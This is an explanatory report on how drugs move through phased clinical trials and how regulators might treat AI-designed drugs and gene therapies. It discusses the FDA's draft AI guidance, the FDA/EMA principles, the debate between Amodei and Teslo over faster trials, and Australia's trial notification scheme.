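# Staged testing and rollout of AI-designed drugs, gene therapies and enhancements

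## How treatments are tested in stages and where AI enters

In clinical trials, researchers give people a treatment to learn whether it is safe and whether it works. They test a new drug in phases, first in a few dozen people, then in a few hundred, then often in a thousand or more. Afterward, a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) decides whether the company may sell it.

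Drug companies now use AI systems to choose a drug's target, the point in the body it should act on, and to work out its structure. An AI-designed intervention is a drug, biologic (a medicine that living cells produce, such as an antibody), gene therapy or enhancement whose target or structure an AI system largely chose. Enhancements are meant to improve healthy people rather than to treat or prevent disease. Regulators, companies and patients have to decide how fast these candidates should move from one testing phase to the next, and how many people should receive them in each. Both decisions depend on what each existing phase is for.

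### From laboratory to pharmacy

In a study for the US health department, Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, estimated averages for every stage across all areas of medicine:

| Stage | Main question | People per trial | Months | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Does it act on its target, and what dose is toxic in animals? | none | 31.2 | 68% |
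| Phase 1 | How much can people tolerate? | 51 | 27.8 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help, and at what dose? | 235 | 34.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | Does it help patients, and what rarer harms appear? | 630 | 38.0 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | Does the evidence justify sale? | none | 16.2 | 88.3% |
| Phase 4, after approval | What happens in wider use? | 708 | 36.6 | |

Of 1,000 candidates that begin laboratory and animal work, at these rates 680 reach human trials, 409 reach Phase 2, 147 reach Phase 3 and 85 reach the market.

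Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is nearly through the stages of testing. Nimbus Therapeutics, a Boston company, discovered it and sold it to the Japanese firm Takeda in late 2022 for $4 billion up front, according to Timmerman Report's *Computation, Chemistry & Culture For Drug Discovery* (2026). The pill blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps carry immune signals, and the chemists wanted it not to affect a related enzyme, JAK1. In laboratory tests it bound TYK2 about 1.7 million times more than JAK1, Takeda's Graham Heap said in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*. Heap added that such a result cannot establish what happens in the body.

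Before any person takes a new drug, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application with its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans. Reviewers then have 30 days to review it, according to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients. They can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which is rare and can happen, for example, because the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the application has too little information to assess it.

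Phase 1 includes the first-in-human trial, in which people receive a new intervention for the first time. Researchers set doses from the animal data and adjust them to find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. Many of the volunteers are healthy, but trials of cancer drugs enroll patients with the type of cancer the drug is meant to treat. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients with the disease, usually a few hundred, which the FDA considers too few to show whether the drug benefits them. Nearly two in three candidates that enter Phase 2 do not advance beyond it. Zasocitinib advanced beyond Phase 2, where about a third of the psoriasis patients in its trial had clear skin after 12 weeks.

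Phase 3 usually contains the pivotal trials, which are meant to supply the main evidence for approval. Zasocitinib had two, with 693 and 1,108 people. Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*, describes how they compared the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an existing treatment. An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to judge whether a treatment works. One endpoint in these trials was clear or almost clear skin at week 16, which 69 to 71% of patients on zasocitinib reached, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. In a separate Phase 3 trial, Takeda compared its pill with deucravacitinib, a rival drug that blocks the same enzyme. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported that skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib.

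Patients with psoriasis can see the result of treatment within months. When the outcome that matters takes years, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug based on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. The FDA granted accelerated approval to iberdomide, a blood cancer drug, in August 2026, according to BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026).

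For an ordinary approval, the company needs adequate data from two large, controlled trials. Reviews take 16.2 months on average, including the time the company spends answering questions, but some are now far shorter. BioCentury counted 40 days from submission to approval for daraxonrasib, another cancer drug, under a priority voucher programme. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported that zasocitinib has a priority review, with a decision due in mid-March 2027. If the FDA approves it, Phase 4 studies and safety monitoring can continue while doctors prescribe the drug.

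All these averages cover wide variation. A Phase 3 trial enrols 233 people on average in blood diseases and 1,209 in pain and anaesthesia, and Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives a range for Phase 3 of 300 to 30,000. The pass rates are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Sertkaya and Berger's rates imply that 12.5% of drugs entering Phase 1 win approval. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the figure at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, down from 7.9% three years before, though it counts a drug once for every disease in which a company develops it. The FDA guide puts the share of drugs that move on from Phase 3 at only 25 to 30%, less than half of Sertkaya and Berger's rate, but cites no data. Sertkaya and Berger's estimate for that step is better because they drew on published studies. Overall, somewhere between one in fifteen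 and one in eight drugs that enter human testing win approval.

Adding up the months in the table would overstate the total, because companies start one phase before the previous one has finished. Phase 2 begins on average 16.6 months after Phase 1 begins. Adjusted for overlap throughout, the route from laboratory to approval takes about 117 months, just under ten years. Laboratory and animal work takes a little more than a quarter of that time, and human trials take nearly six years.

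### Why the first groups are small

Suppose a drug seriously harms one person in 100. If 51 people take it, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. With 235 people it is 91%. For a harm that affects one person in 1,000, the chance is 5% with 51 people, 21% with 235 and 47% with 630. The chances are lower in real trials, because some participants take a placebo and some harms appear only after the trial has ended.

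That is a reason to run large trials, but the first trial should still be small. A drug that badly injures one person in five would injure about ten people in an average Phase 1 trial, which is enough to reveal the danger. In an average Phase 3 trial, it would injure about 126. Researchers therefore increase exposure, meaning how many people have received an intervention and for how long, only as earlier results rule out the more common and more severe harms. Any harms still undetected at each step should be rarer, slower to appear or milder than those researchers have already looked for.

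Thalidomide is the standard example of a drug that reached many people before its risks were known. The German company Chemie-Grünenthal released it in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until its ban in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug. Physicians handed out free sample packets. Nobody will ever know how many women took it, but more than 10,000 children were born with deformities.

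The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. A company then had to show the FDA only that its drug was safe, and if reviewers missed a sixty-day deadline, the drug could go on sale anyway. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer and one of seven full-time reviewers, asked the manufacturer, Merrell, for better evidence at the end of the sixty days. She did not necessarily think thalidomide was dangerous, but she thought Merrell had not proved it safe, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Doctors still tied 17 US births to the drug. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy for rare diseases, notes that before 1962 companies could freely send experimental drugs to qualified investigators so long as the label said what they were.

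Congress responded in October 1962 by unanimously passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Senator Estes Kefauver's original bill, written partly to lower drug prices, had stalled. The version that passed required companies to show "substantial evidence" that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe, as was already required, Bridget Henig explains in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The evidence had to come from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, and companies had to report serious side effects after approval. The Amendments also gave the FDA oversight of drug development, whereas before it had mainly judged finished applications.

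Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so it is a little odd that the safety disaster it caused led to a rule about efficacy. But nobody can call a risk acceptable without knowing how patients benefit, and a controlled trial that measures benefit also gives researchers a comparison group for counting harms. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "knee-jerk legislation" that entrenched animal testing, and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. This is a serious objection to trusting animal data but a weaker one to staged human trials, because the less animal tests can reveal, the more important it is to keep the first human groups small. Even modern phased trials could miss the harm from a drug like thalidomide unless pregnant women took part and researchers followed them until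 they gave birth.

### What AI does along the way

AI can choose a drug's target, which is the protein or gene the drug should act on. It can also design or refine the molecule and predict how it will behave in the body, including whether it will be toxic, before a chemist makes it. Mistakes in these jobs tend to surface at different stages. Animal tests or Phase 1 trials may expose a bad toxicity prediction fairly quickly, while a drug with a badly chosen target may pass both and fail only in Phase 2 or 3, when patients do not improve.

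AI can also help with the trial itself, for instance by analysing its data, which is largely separate from the question of who or what designed the drug. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between these uses. In some trials AI is part of the care, such as an algorithm that controls the flow of an anaesthetic. In others researchers use it to find patterns in the data. When AI designs a drug, the design is complete before the trial starts, and the volunteers take a fixed molecule like any other.

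Alex Zhavoronkov, the head of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, counts roughly 1,200 steps in advancing a single drug candidate. He said at a 2026 conference, covered in SynBioBeta's *Generative Biology Is Rewriting The Rules Of Drug Discovery*, that AI can speed up many of them. But AI cannot make up for poor biology, unreliable manufacturing or a trial in the wrong patients. On the timeline above, a typical drug would still need more than seven years of trials and review even if AI cut the time for laboratory and animal work to nothing.

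### Zasocitinib and the "AI-designed" label

There is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-designed. In Heap's account of zasocitinib, chemists at Nimbus designed the molecule and worked with the software company Schrödinger, whose AI-assisted tools tested how well each compound fitted the enzyme's pocket. The tools let them screen far more compounds than they otherwise could have, more than 13,000 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), with a mix of physics-based simulation and machine learning. The enzyme was already a known drug target, but Heap still refers to the drug's "AI design features". Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, declined in an interview with the trade outlet PharmaVoice to call a compound from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

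Tummino has the stronger argument. AI widened the search for zasocitinib, but human chemists set the search's goal and did much of the sorting with physics-based calculations, so it is at most a borderline case of an AI-designed drug. Rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs), fits that label much better, because generative AI supplied both its target and its molecule. Generate Biomedicines says only that it "optimized" its asthma antibody, GB-0895, with AI to bind more tightly and last longer in the body.

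Any rule that gave AI-designed drugs a faster route or an extra test would need to define "AI-designed". If the definition were vague, a company could meet it or avoid it by describing the same chemistry in different words.

### The pipeline in late 2026

Trial registries don't show how many drug candidates were designed with AI. Rokach found 8,532 AI-related trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, but had to leave out drugs whose entries do not mention AI, such as rentosertib. Company figures give a minimum count. SynBioBeta reported that in August 2026 Insilico had one drug in Phase 3, three in Phase 2 and eight in Phase 1. Adding GB-0895 and zasocitinib, from two other companies, brings the total to at least 14, if zasocitinib counts as AI-designed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, wrote in July that few AI drugs had reached trials.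 Some of those have already dropped out, including Verge Genomics's candidate for the nerve disease ALS.

No AI-designed drug had won full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its tracker on 18 November 2026. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. GB-0895 is in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, with about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, began dosing in September 2026, and its main results should be available around October 2029.

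## The case for judging AI-designed treatments by the same tests

Under product-based regulation, a regulator judges a treatment by what it is and what it does to patients, regardless of who or what designed it. Drug law mostly works this way already. Exenatide, a diabetes drug, copies a molecule from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, and had to go through the same phases of testing as drugs that chemists invented. Supporters of this approach want regulators to treat AI as another source of molecules.

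### Why the designer should not matter

Suppose two companies develop the same molecule, one with AI and the other through years of work by chemists. The two pills would bind the same proteins, break down in the liver in the same way and cause the same side effects. If a regulator required a longer trial for one of them, the company would have to enroll extra volunteers to look for a difference that cannot exist.

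If an AI system had designed several successful drugs, a company would have reason to expect the system's next candidate to do well, even before it was tested, and might sensibly fund it first. But a trial measures a drug's effects in patients directly, and a large trial is much better evidence than the designer's record.

A special category would also be hard to enforce. Regulators can't tell from a molecule how it was designed, so they would depend on the company's account of which ideas came from software. A company facing extra tests could have a chemist change a few atoms and call the result human-designed. It might also stop using AI to screen for toxicity, which would make its drugs less safe. Once most chemists use AI routinely, nearly every new drug would fall into the category.

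### Matching the evidence to the uncertainty

Neutral rules can require different evidence for different drugs. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, propose tying every major evidence requirement to a stated uncertainty that it is meant to resolve. Regulators would accept lab data, validated models, records from ordinary care or a small targeted study if any of these could resolve it, and would insist on a randomised trial if nothing else could.

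Epstein and Niazi contrast two drugs. The first is a biosimilar, a near copy of a biologic already on the market. Trials of the original have shown that it helps patients, so the main uncertainty is whether the copy is close enough to behave the same way. Chemists can compare the structure and function of both products in great detail, and pharmacologists can check that the body handles them alike. Another efficacy trial may add little, because patients vary so much that it could easily miss a small difference between the products that a laboratory would detect. Epstein and Niazi say the FDA increasingly accepts that makers of biosimilars may not need these trials.

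The second example is a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target no one has validated in humans. Even if its makers knew the position of every atom and had a convincing model of the disease, they would not know whether acting on that target slows the disease. They would need a trial that measures outcomes patients care about to find out, because further study of the molecule could not answer the question.

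Either product would have the same unknowns if AI had designed it. The same reasoning applies to two drugs now in late trials. Trials of deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, so the trials of zasocitinib, which also blocks TYK2, mainly had to establish how well it works and what side effects it has. For rentosertib, AI chose the target as well as the molecule, so Insilico's trials must also show that acting on the target helps patients with scarred lungs. A regulator can require more evidence for rentosertib because its target is less proven, without defining "AI-designed".

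The proposal is weakest against harms that nobody anticipates. Thalidomide's makers did not list limb deformities as an open question before they sold the drug. Large trials sometimes reveal such harms, and a regulator who waived a trial because other evidence had answered every listed question would lose that protection. The sensible fix is to treat unexpected harm as a separate uncertainty that shrinks only as more people take the drug for longer. Years of experience with the original drug have already reduced this uncertainty for a biosimilar, whereas a new molecule has no such record.

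Epstein and Niazi do add safeguards. They say companies should test their models against what happened to real patients, not only against other models, and should show reviewers the models' training data, assumptions and known failure modes, and that monitoring should continue after approval. But they don't explain how a regulator should decide that a model is good enough to replace other evidence, for which the FDA has a draft procedure.

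### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies, covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It explicitly excludes drug discovery, so a company does not have to justify the model that designed its molecule. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Global regulators set out principles for safe AI across the medicines lifecycle*, Amira Guirguis of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society made the same distinction between using AI to support research and relying on it as formal evidence for approval.

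The distinction between discovery and evidence makes sense because later tests can expose a bad design, whereas bad evidence may lead directly to a bad decision. The same model can be used for both. Chemists are doing discovery when they use its toxicity predictions to choose between candidates, but if the company submits those predictions so that it can run fewer animal studies, they are evidence and the guidance applies.

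In the first three steps, the company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the model's context of use and assesses the risk. The context of use is the specific question that the model's output is meant to help answer, together with the part the output will play in answering it. Risk depends on the model's influence, meaning how much the decision rests on it compared with other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA gives two invented examples:

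| | Drug A, in a clinical trial | Drug B, in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can safely go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone sorts people into high and low risk, using lab values and other baseline data | The model checks images of every vial, and the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch |
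| Model's influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

In both cases an error could hurt someone. Drug B's model is less risky because the manufacturer does not rely on it alone.

The fourth step is a plan for showing that the model is credible. The company describes how the model works, the data used to build it, and the planned tests. The test data must be independent of the development data, for example by coming from a different trial or health system. If people will act on the model's output, the company should test the people and the model together. As the risk rises, the FDA expects a stricter pass mark and more documentation. It urges companies to discuss the plan with reviewers before carrying it out.

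The company carries out the plan (step five) and reports the results, along with any departures from the plan (step six). In step seven, the company and the FDA judge whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it is not, the company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, add controls that reduce the risk, or try another modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise or abandon the proposed use. With Drug A, the company might send people home only when both the model and a physician considered them low risk. Models that stay in use, such as those in a factory, also need regular checks because their accuracy can fall when the incoming data change.

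This is a reasonable way to decide how much to trust a model, and reviewers already have experience with AI in submissions. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. But the guidance is not binding, and the same web page still listed it as a draft in mid-2026. Drug Discovery News also describes it as "still pending finalization".

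Changes in the agency's leadership may slow things further. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed AI there, and Jeremy Walsh, its chief AI officer, had left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that in July the agency's drug centre added guidance on checking AI software in manufacturing and clinical studies to its plans for the year.

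### Joint principles and the EU's AI Act

The FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), agreed on ten principles in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) starts from the existing rule that a drug must show quality, efficacy and safety, and says that the use of AI should reinforce it. The principles call for:

- ethical, human-centred design
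- validation and oversight in proportion to risk
- adherence to existing legal and technical standards
- a clear context of use
- expertise in both the AI and the field where it is used
- traceable records of data and analysis
- sound methods for building models
- tests of the whole system, including how people work with it
- monitoring and re-evaluation over time
- plain-language information for users and patients

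Like the FDA's draft, the FDA and EMA's guiding principles apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence, from laboratory studies to monitoring after approval, and they set no separate standard for AI-designed drugs. They are too general to decide a difficult case, and McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that they are not formal guidance.

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It exempts AI systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. A model that a company builds only to design candidate drugs appears to qualify. The exemption is less clear for a general-purpose chatbot that chemists use, because its developer built it for many purposes. Even without the exemption, most uses of AI in developing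 and making medicines would fall outside the high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

A European company can design a molecule with AI without having the model assessed under the AI Act, but it still needs permission to test the molecule in people and must meet the usual standards to sell it.

### Objections to neutral rules

Regulators can judge a drug without understanding how AI arrived at its design. Some critics disagree, and Copo (2025) argues in *AI in drug discovery* that a company that cannot explain why its model chose a compound will struggle to meet the burden of proof. But an explanation of the design is not evidence about the drug. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients stayed unconscious and woke up. Knowing a drug's mechanism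 does help researchers guess which harms to look for, so a regulator might reasonably ask for more safety data when nobody understands it. The regulator should ask the same of a drug that a chemist found by luck.

In *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI*, Singh, Zhou and Auclair (2025) want regulators to oversee the AI systems and platforms behind drugs as well as the drugs themselves. They imagine a company asking to begin human trials of an AI-designed protein unlike any in nature, with computer simulations in place of animal toxicology. This should worry a reviewer mainly because the protein is unfamiliar and the animal data are missing. Under existing rules, the FDA could put the trial on hold for lack of information. The agency's draft framework would also cover the simulations, because they would strongly influence a decision that could lead to deaths. Rules that treat AI-designed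 drugs like any others can therefore deal with this case, provided that reviewers apply them strictly.

The main objection is that the rules only look neutral. Regulators developed them when human chemists were producing candidates fairly slowly, mostly by varying known kinds of molecules. AI could increase the number and variety of candidates. Epstein and Niazi, who favour judging the product, warn that candidates may soon arrive faster than the FDA's old infrastructure can handle. The UK government wants AI to help produce trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for faster trials.

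Having more candidates would not by itself make each approval less reliable. By convention, a trial succeeds only if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% (one in 40) chance of doing so well by luck. A useless drug's chance of passing two such trials is about one in 1,600. If companies put 1,600 useless drugs into pivotal trials, about one would pass both, while about 40 would pass if the FDA required only one trial. Having many weak candidates is therefore a reason to keep the two-trial standard for every drug.

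The trials would be a bigger problem. Two Phase 3 trials for each of those 1,600 drugs, at the average size of 630 people per trial, would need about two million participants. Companies pay for the trials, so they have a reason to drop weak candidates early, but they would still compete for patients and reviewers' time.

If the FDA has too few reviewers, it should hire more, whether or not AI designed the drugs. Companies already pay fees toward the cost of FDA review, and the FDA has proposed new terms for 2028 to 2032. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* says that the proposal would match those resources to the expected workload. The FDA would also give priority to companies' questions about the design of pivotal trials, so that they could fix problems before enrolling patients, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress must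 pass new legislation before the current fee programme expires in September 2027. The plan may still be too small, because it requires predicting how many drug candidates AI will produce by 2032.

The variety of AI-designed products is harder to deal with, because a new kind of molecule might cause harm that standard animal and blood tests cannot detect. But product-based rules can treat unfamiliar products differently, as regulators already do with gene therapies because of how they act in the body. Regulators could ask for extra tests of any protein with no natural counterpart, whether a human or an AI designed it. That would cover the risk better than a rule for all AI-designed products, which would also apply to a small change to a familiar pill. It would not cover errors shared by many products that the same AI model designed, since reviewers who judge each product separately may never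 see the pattern.

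## The case for faster trials

Regulators may take longer than necessary over every drug, even if they should hold them all to the same standard. Two arguments for faster trials often appear together, but they differ on what causes the delay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks regulators built their procedures for drugs that mostly fail, and that these procedures will work badly for the better drugs AI designs. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, thinks better drugs will be delayed just as long unless trials become easier to run.

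### Amodei's argument: better drugs will overload the system

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei blamed much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. Trials of drugs that work very well go faster. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thought two months would arguably have been right. He believed that even if each drug took about a year from start to finish, AI could still bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years, provided companies tested many drugs at once.

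The statistics partly support him. Suppose 20% of patients on a placebo get worse within a year. To have a 90% chance of showing that a drug lowers this to 15%, researchers need about 2,400 patients. If the drug lowers it to 5%, they need about 200. But they would have to follow each patient for a year in either trial, and the smaller one would miss more side effects. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the 100 people taking the drug in the smaller trial, compared with about 70% among the 1,200 taking it in the larger one.

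Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, cleared or almost cleared the skin of about six times as many patients as the placebo did. A trial of 40 people would very probably have detected an effect that large, but Takeda enrolled 1,801 in its two pivotal trials. The extra patients let Takeda compare the pill with an existing treatment and look for less common side effects.

By June 2026, Amodei was more worried about the regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he predicts that AI will lead to many more candidates entering trials, and that they will be safer and more beneficial, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. Yet a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the FDA's or EMA's process. He attributes this partly to the agencies' assumption that candidates often don't work, and often have serious safety problems when they do. He writes that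 without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system.

He wants regulators to decide now what it would take for them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments, so that companies can use the methods as soon as they work. His examples include:

- models of how the body handles a drug and responds to it
- toxicity predictions that replace tests in several animal species
- better dose selection, so that trials need to test fewer doses
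- synthetic control arms, which are comparison groups built from existing data or simulations to reduce the number of patients a trial must recruit
- new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and for diseases that destroy brain cells

Amodei also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval, and warns agencies against "excessive skepticism" when a treatment unexpectedly works very well. He is much stricter about AI itself. In the same essay, he calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release, because he thinks they pose dangers nobody has experience handling.

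Setting standards early is the strongest part of the proposal. Companies would know what to aim for, and a regulator would commit to nothing until a method passed. The FDA's seven draft steps already give companies a way to present a model, but they don't specify how accurate a toxicity prediction must be before it can replace an animal study. The call for less scepticism is weaker. A regulator can't tell in advance which candidates will work very well, and it can only learn that AI-designed drugs fail less often from trials that could have shown the opposite.

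### Teslo's argument: better drugs still need slow trials

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Few drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well change that. But however good the drug is, it takes time to find 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, ship refrigerated vials across several states, and work out what an unclear regulation requires.

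She also distinguishes learning trials from validation trials. In learning trials, which are small and early, researchers find out how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, and can quickly change course. Validation trials, mostly in Phase 3, are large and confirm whether the treatment works under defined conditions. Teslo thinks AI will need far more data from learning trials before it can make success so nearly certain that validation might seem like a formality, because developers now train most of their models on results from cells and animals, which are an imperfect guide to people. Faster learning trials would therefore help AI design better drugs, and better drugs would in turn help speed up the trials.

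Her best evidence comes from osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mainly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce the disease unusually well in rats by removing their ovaries, and a drug that works in these rats usually works in people. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of Phase 3 trials, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. AI's supporters hope for roughly this kind of improvement in other diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis candidates remain in late-stage trials, even though such a high success rate should make companies eager to develop these drugs.

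Teslo blames the endpoint, because the trials have to show that patients break fewer bones, and even people at high risk rarely break one in any given year. A Phase 3 trial therefore enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

If 4% of patients on an existing treatment break a bone within three years, a company needs about 14,000 people to show that a new drug lowers this to 3%. If the drug lowered it to 1%, the company would need only about 1,100 people, or about 3,500 to get an answer in one year if the drug worked from the start. So Teslo is right that a drug being likely to succeed doesn't shorten its trial, but a much larger effect could. Amodei's forecast depends on AI producing drugs with much larger effects, which is a bolder prediction than AI producing drugs that fail less often.

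Higher success rates could still save some time between trials. Companies usually want Phase 2 results before they pay for Phase 3, because most candidates don't advance. If nine in ten did, more companies might start Phase 3 early and accept that they would sometimes waste money. The osteoporosis example suggests this would not help much where Phase 3 itself is the expensive part.

### Ageing and the choice of diseases

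Ageing is the extreme case, because showing that a drug extends life or keeps people healthy for longer would mean following large numbers of people for decades. Few investors will pay for that, and a patent might expire before the results arrived. Amodei made a similar point in 2024 when he guessed that the most important thing still needed to lengthen lives might be reliable biological markers of ageing that a drug could not improve without slowing ageing itself.

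Slow endpoints also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites 2015 research on cancer drugs, which found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Private investment in blood cancers was 112% higher. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay as they are, companies will probably develop most of the new drugs for diseases whose trials give quick results, whether or not those diseases do the most harm.

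Teslo and Amodei both want better surrogate endpoints, though one that fails to predict how patients fare could let useless drugs onto the market. AI can help find candidates by searching data from many trials. Teslo doubts that finding them is the hard part, because researchers spent 12 years trying to get regulators to accept bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, even though scientists knew how to measure it. The delay came from trial data scattered among companies, an unclear and lengthy approval process, and a lack of funding for something every company could use once one had paid for it. Her example also supports Amodei's advice to start setting standards now.

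### What a year of delay costs

When a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good drug, some patients die whom the drug would have saved. Nobody can tell which patients those were, and no agency counts their deaths. Doctors can often identify the people injured by a harmful drug, however, so officials who expect blame only for approving harmful drugs have a reason to be too cautious.

The cost is easy to estimate if the benefit is known. Suppose 100,000 people a year develop a disease that kills 10% of them within a year, and a new drug would reduce that to 8%. The deaths caused by each year of delay are

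100,000 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 2,000,

or between five and six a day. For a milder benefit the same sum gives a smaller number. A cancer drug that extends life by three months in 10,000 patients a year would provide 2,500 extra years of life for each year sooner that it arrived.

The trouble is that nobody knows the benefit until the trials are over, and most candidates turn out not to have one. Suppose a regulator let all 100,000 patients take every such candidate a year early, without waiting for the remaining tests. Sertkaya and Berger's pass rates give a rough idea of the result, if approval is a fair sign that a drug works:

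| Stage reached | Chance of approval | Expected lives saved per candidate | Average rise in death risk from failed drugs that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering Phase 1 | 12.5% | 250 | 0.3 percentage points |
| Entering Phase 2 | 20.8% | 415 | 0.5 |
| Entering Phase 3 | 57.8% | 1,157 | 2.7 |
| Under FDA review | 88.3% | 1,766 | 15 |

At the start of Phase 1, the expected gain is 250 lives, an eighth of 2,000. Early release would kill more patients than it saved if the candidates that fail killed even one extra patient in 350 on average. At the start of Phase 3, they would have to kill about one in 36 for early release to do more harm than good. The case for early access is therefore much stronger near the end of testing, especially for patients who have no other treatment.

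Ineffective drugs would be a problem even if they were harmless. Patients would take seven useless drugs for every useful one from the Phase 1 group, sometimes in place of a treatment that works. Without controlled trials, their doctors might never learn which drugs were useful.

The result is very different when the year saved is a year of paperwork. The trials would still screen out the failures, so each successful drug of this kind would save the full 2,000 lives with no extra risk to patients. Anyone who cites the harm of delay should therefore say what researchers were doing during it. Amodei's COVID example is weak because companies were testing the vaccines in people for most of the seven months he would have cut. Two months in, nobody had the results. The wait looks like pure loss now because we know that the vaccines worked.

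### Australia's notification scheme

Teslo's main proposal for learning trials comes from Australia. To start most kinds of early trial there, a company needs approval from a Human Research Ethics Committee, whose scientific reviewers include doctors and toxicologists. The company then notifies the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and can begin. The regulator does not repeat the committee's review, but it can inspect the trial and stop it if it is unsafe.

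In the United States, a company needs permission from the FDA and approval from an institutional review board, the American equivalent of the ethics committee. Teslo would have companies notify the FDA by default, rather than seek its permission, for most first trials of small molecules (ordinary chemical drugs, such as zasocitinib). Accredited review boards with more expertise would check the science and toxicology. The FDA could still put trials on hold and step in for high-risk products such as new kinds of gene therapy.

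She reports that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones, though this figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, puts the time from final protocol to the start of an Australian trial at under 70 days.

The idea has support from both parties in Congress. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, a July 2026 overview by the law firm Cooley, lists three proposals, none of which is law. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, wants a pilot of quicker clearance for low-risk Phase 1 studies. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, has drafted a bill that would have the FDA test oversight by outside organisations. The House Appropriations Committee has encouraged the FDA to try an Australian-style system.

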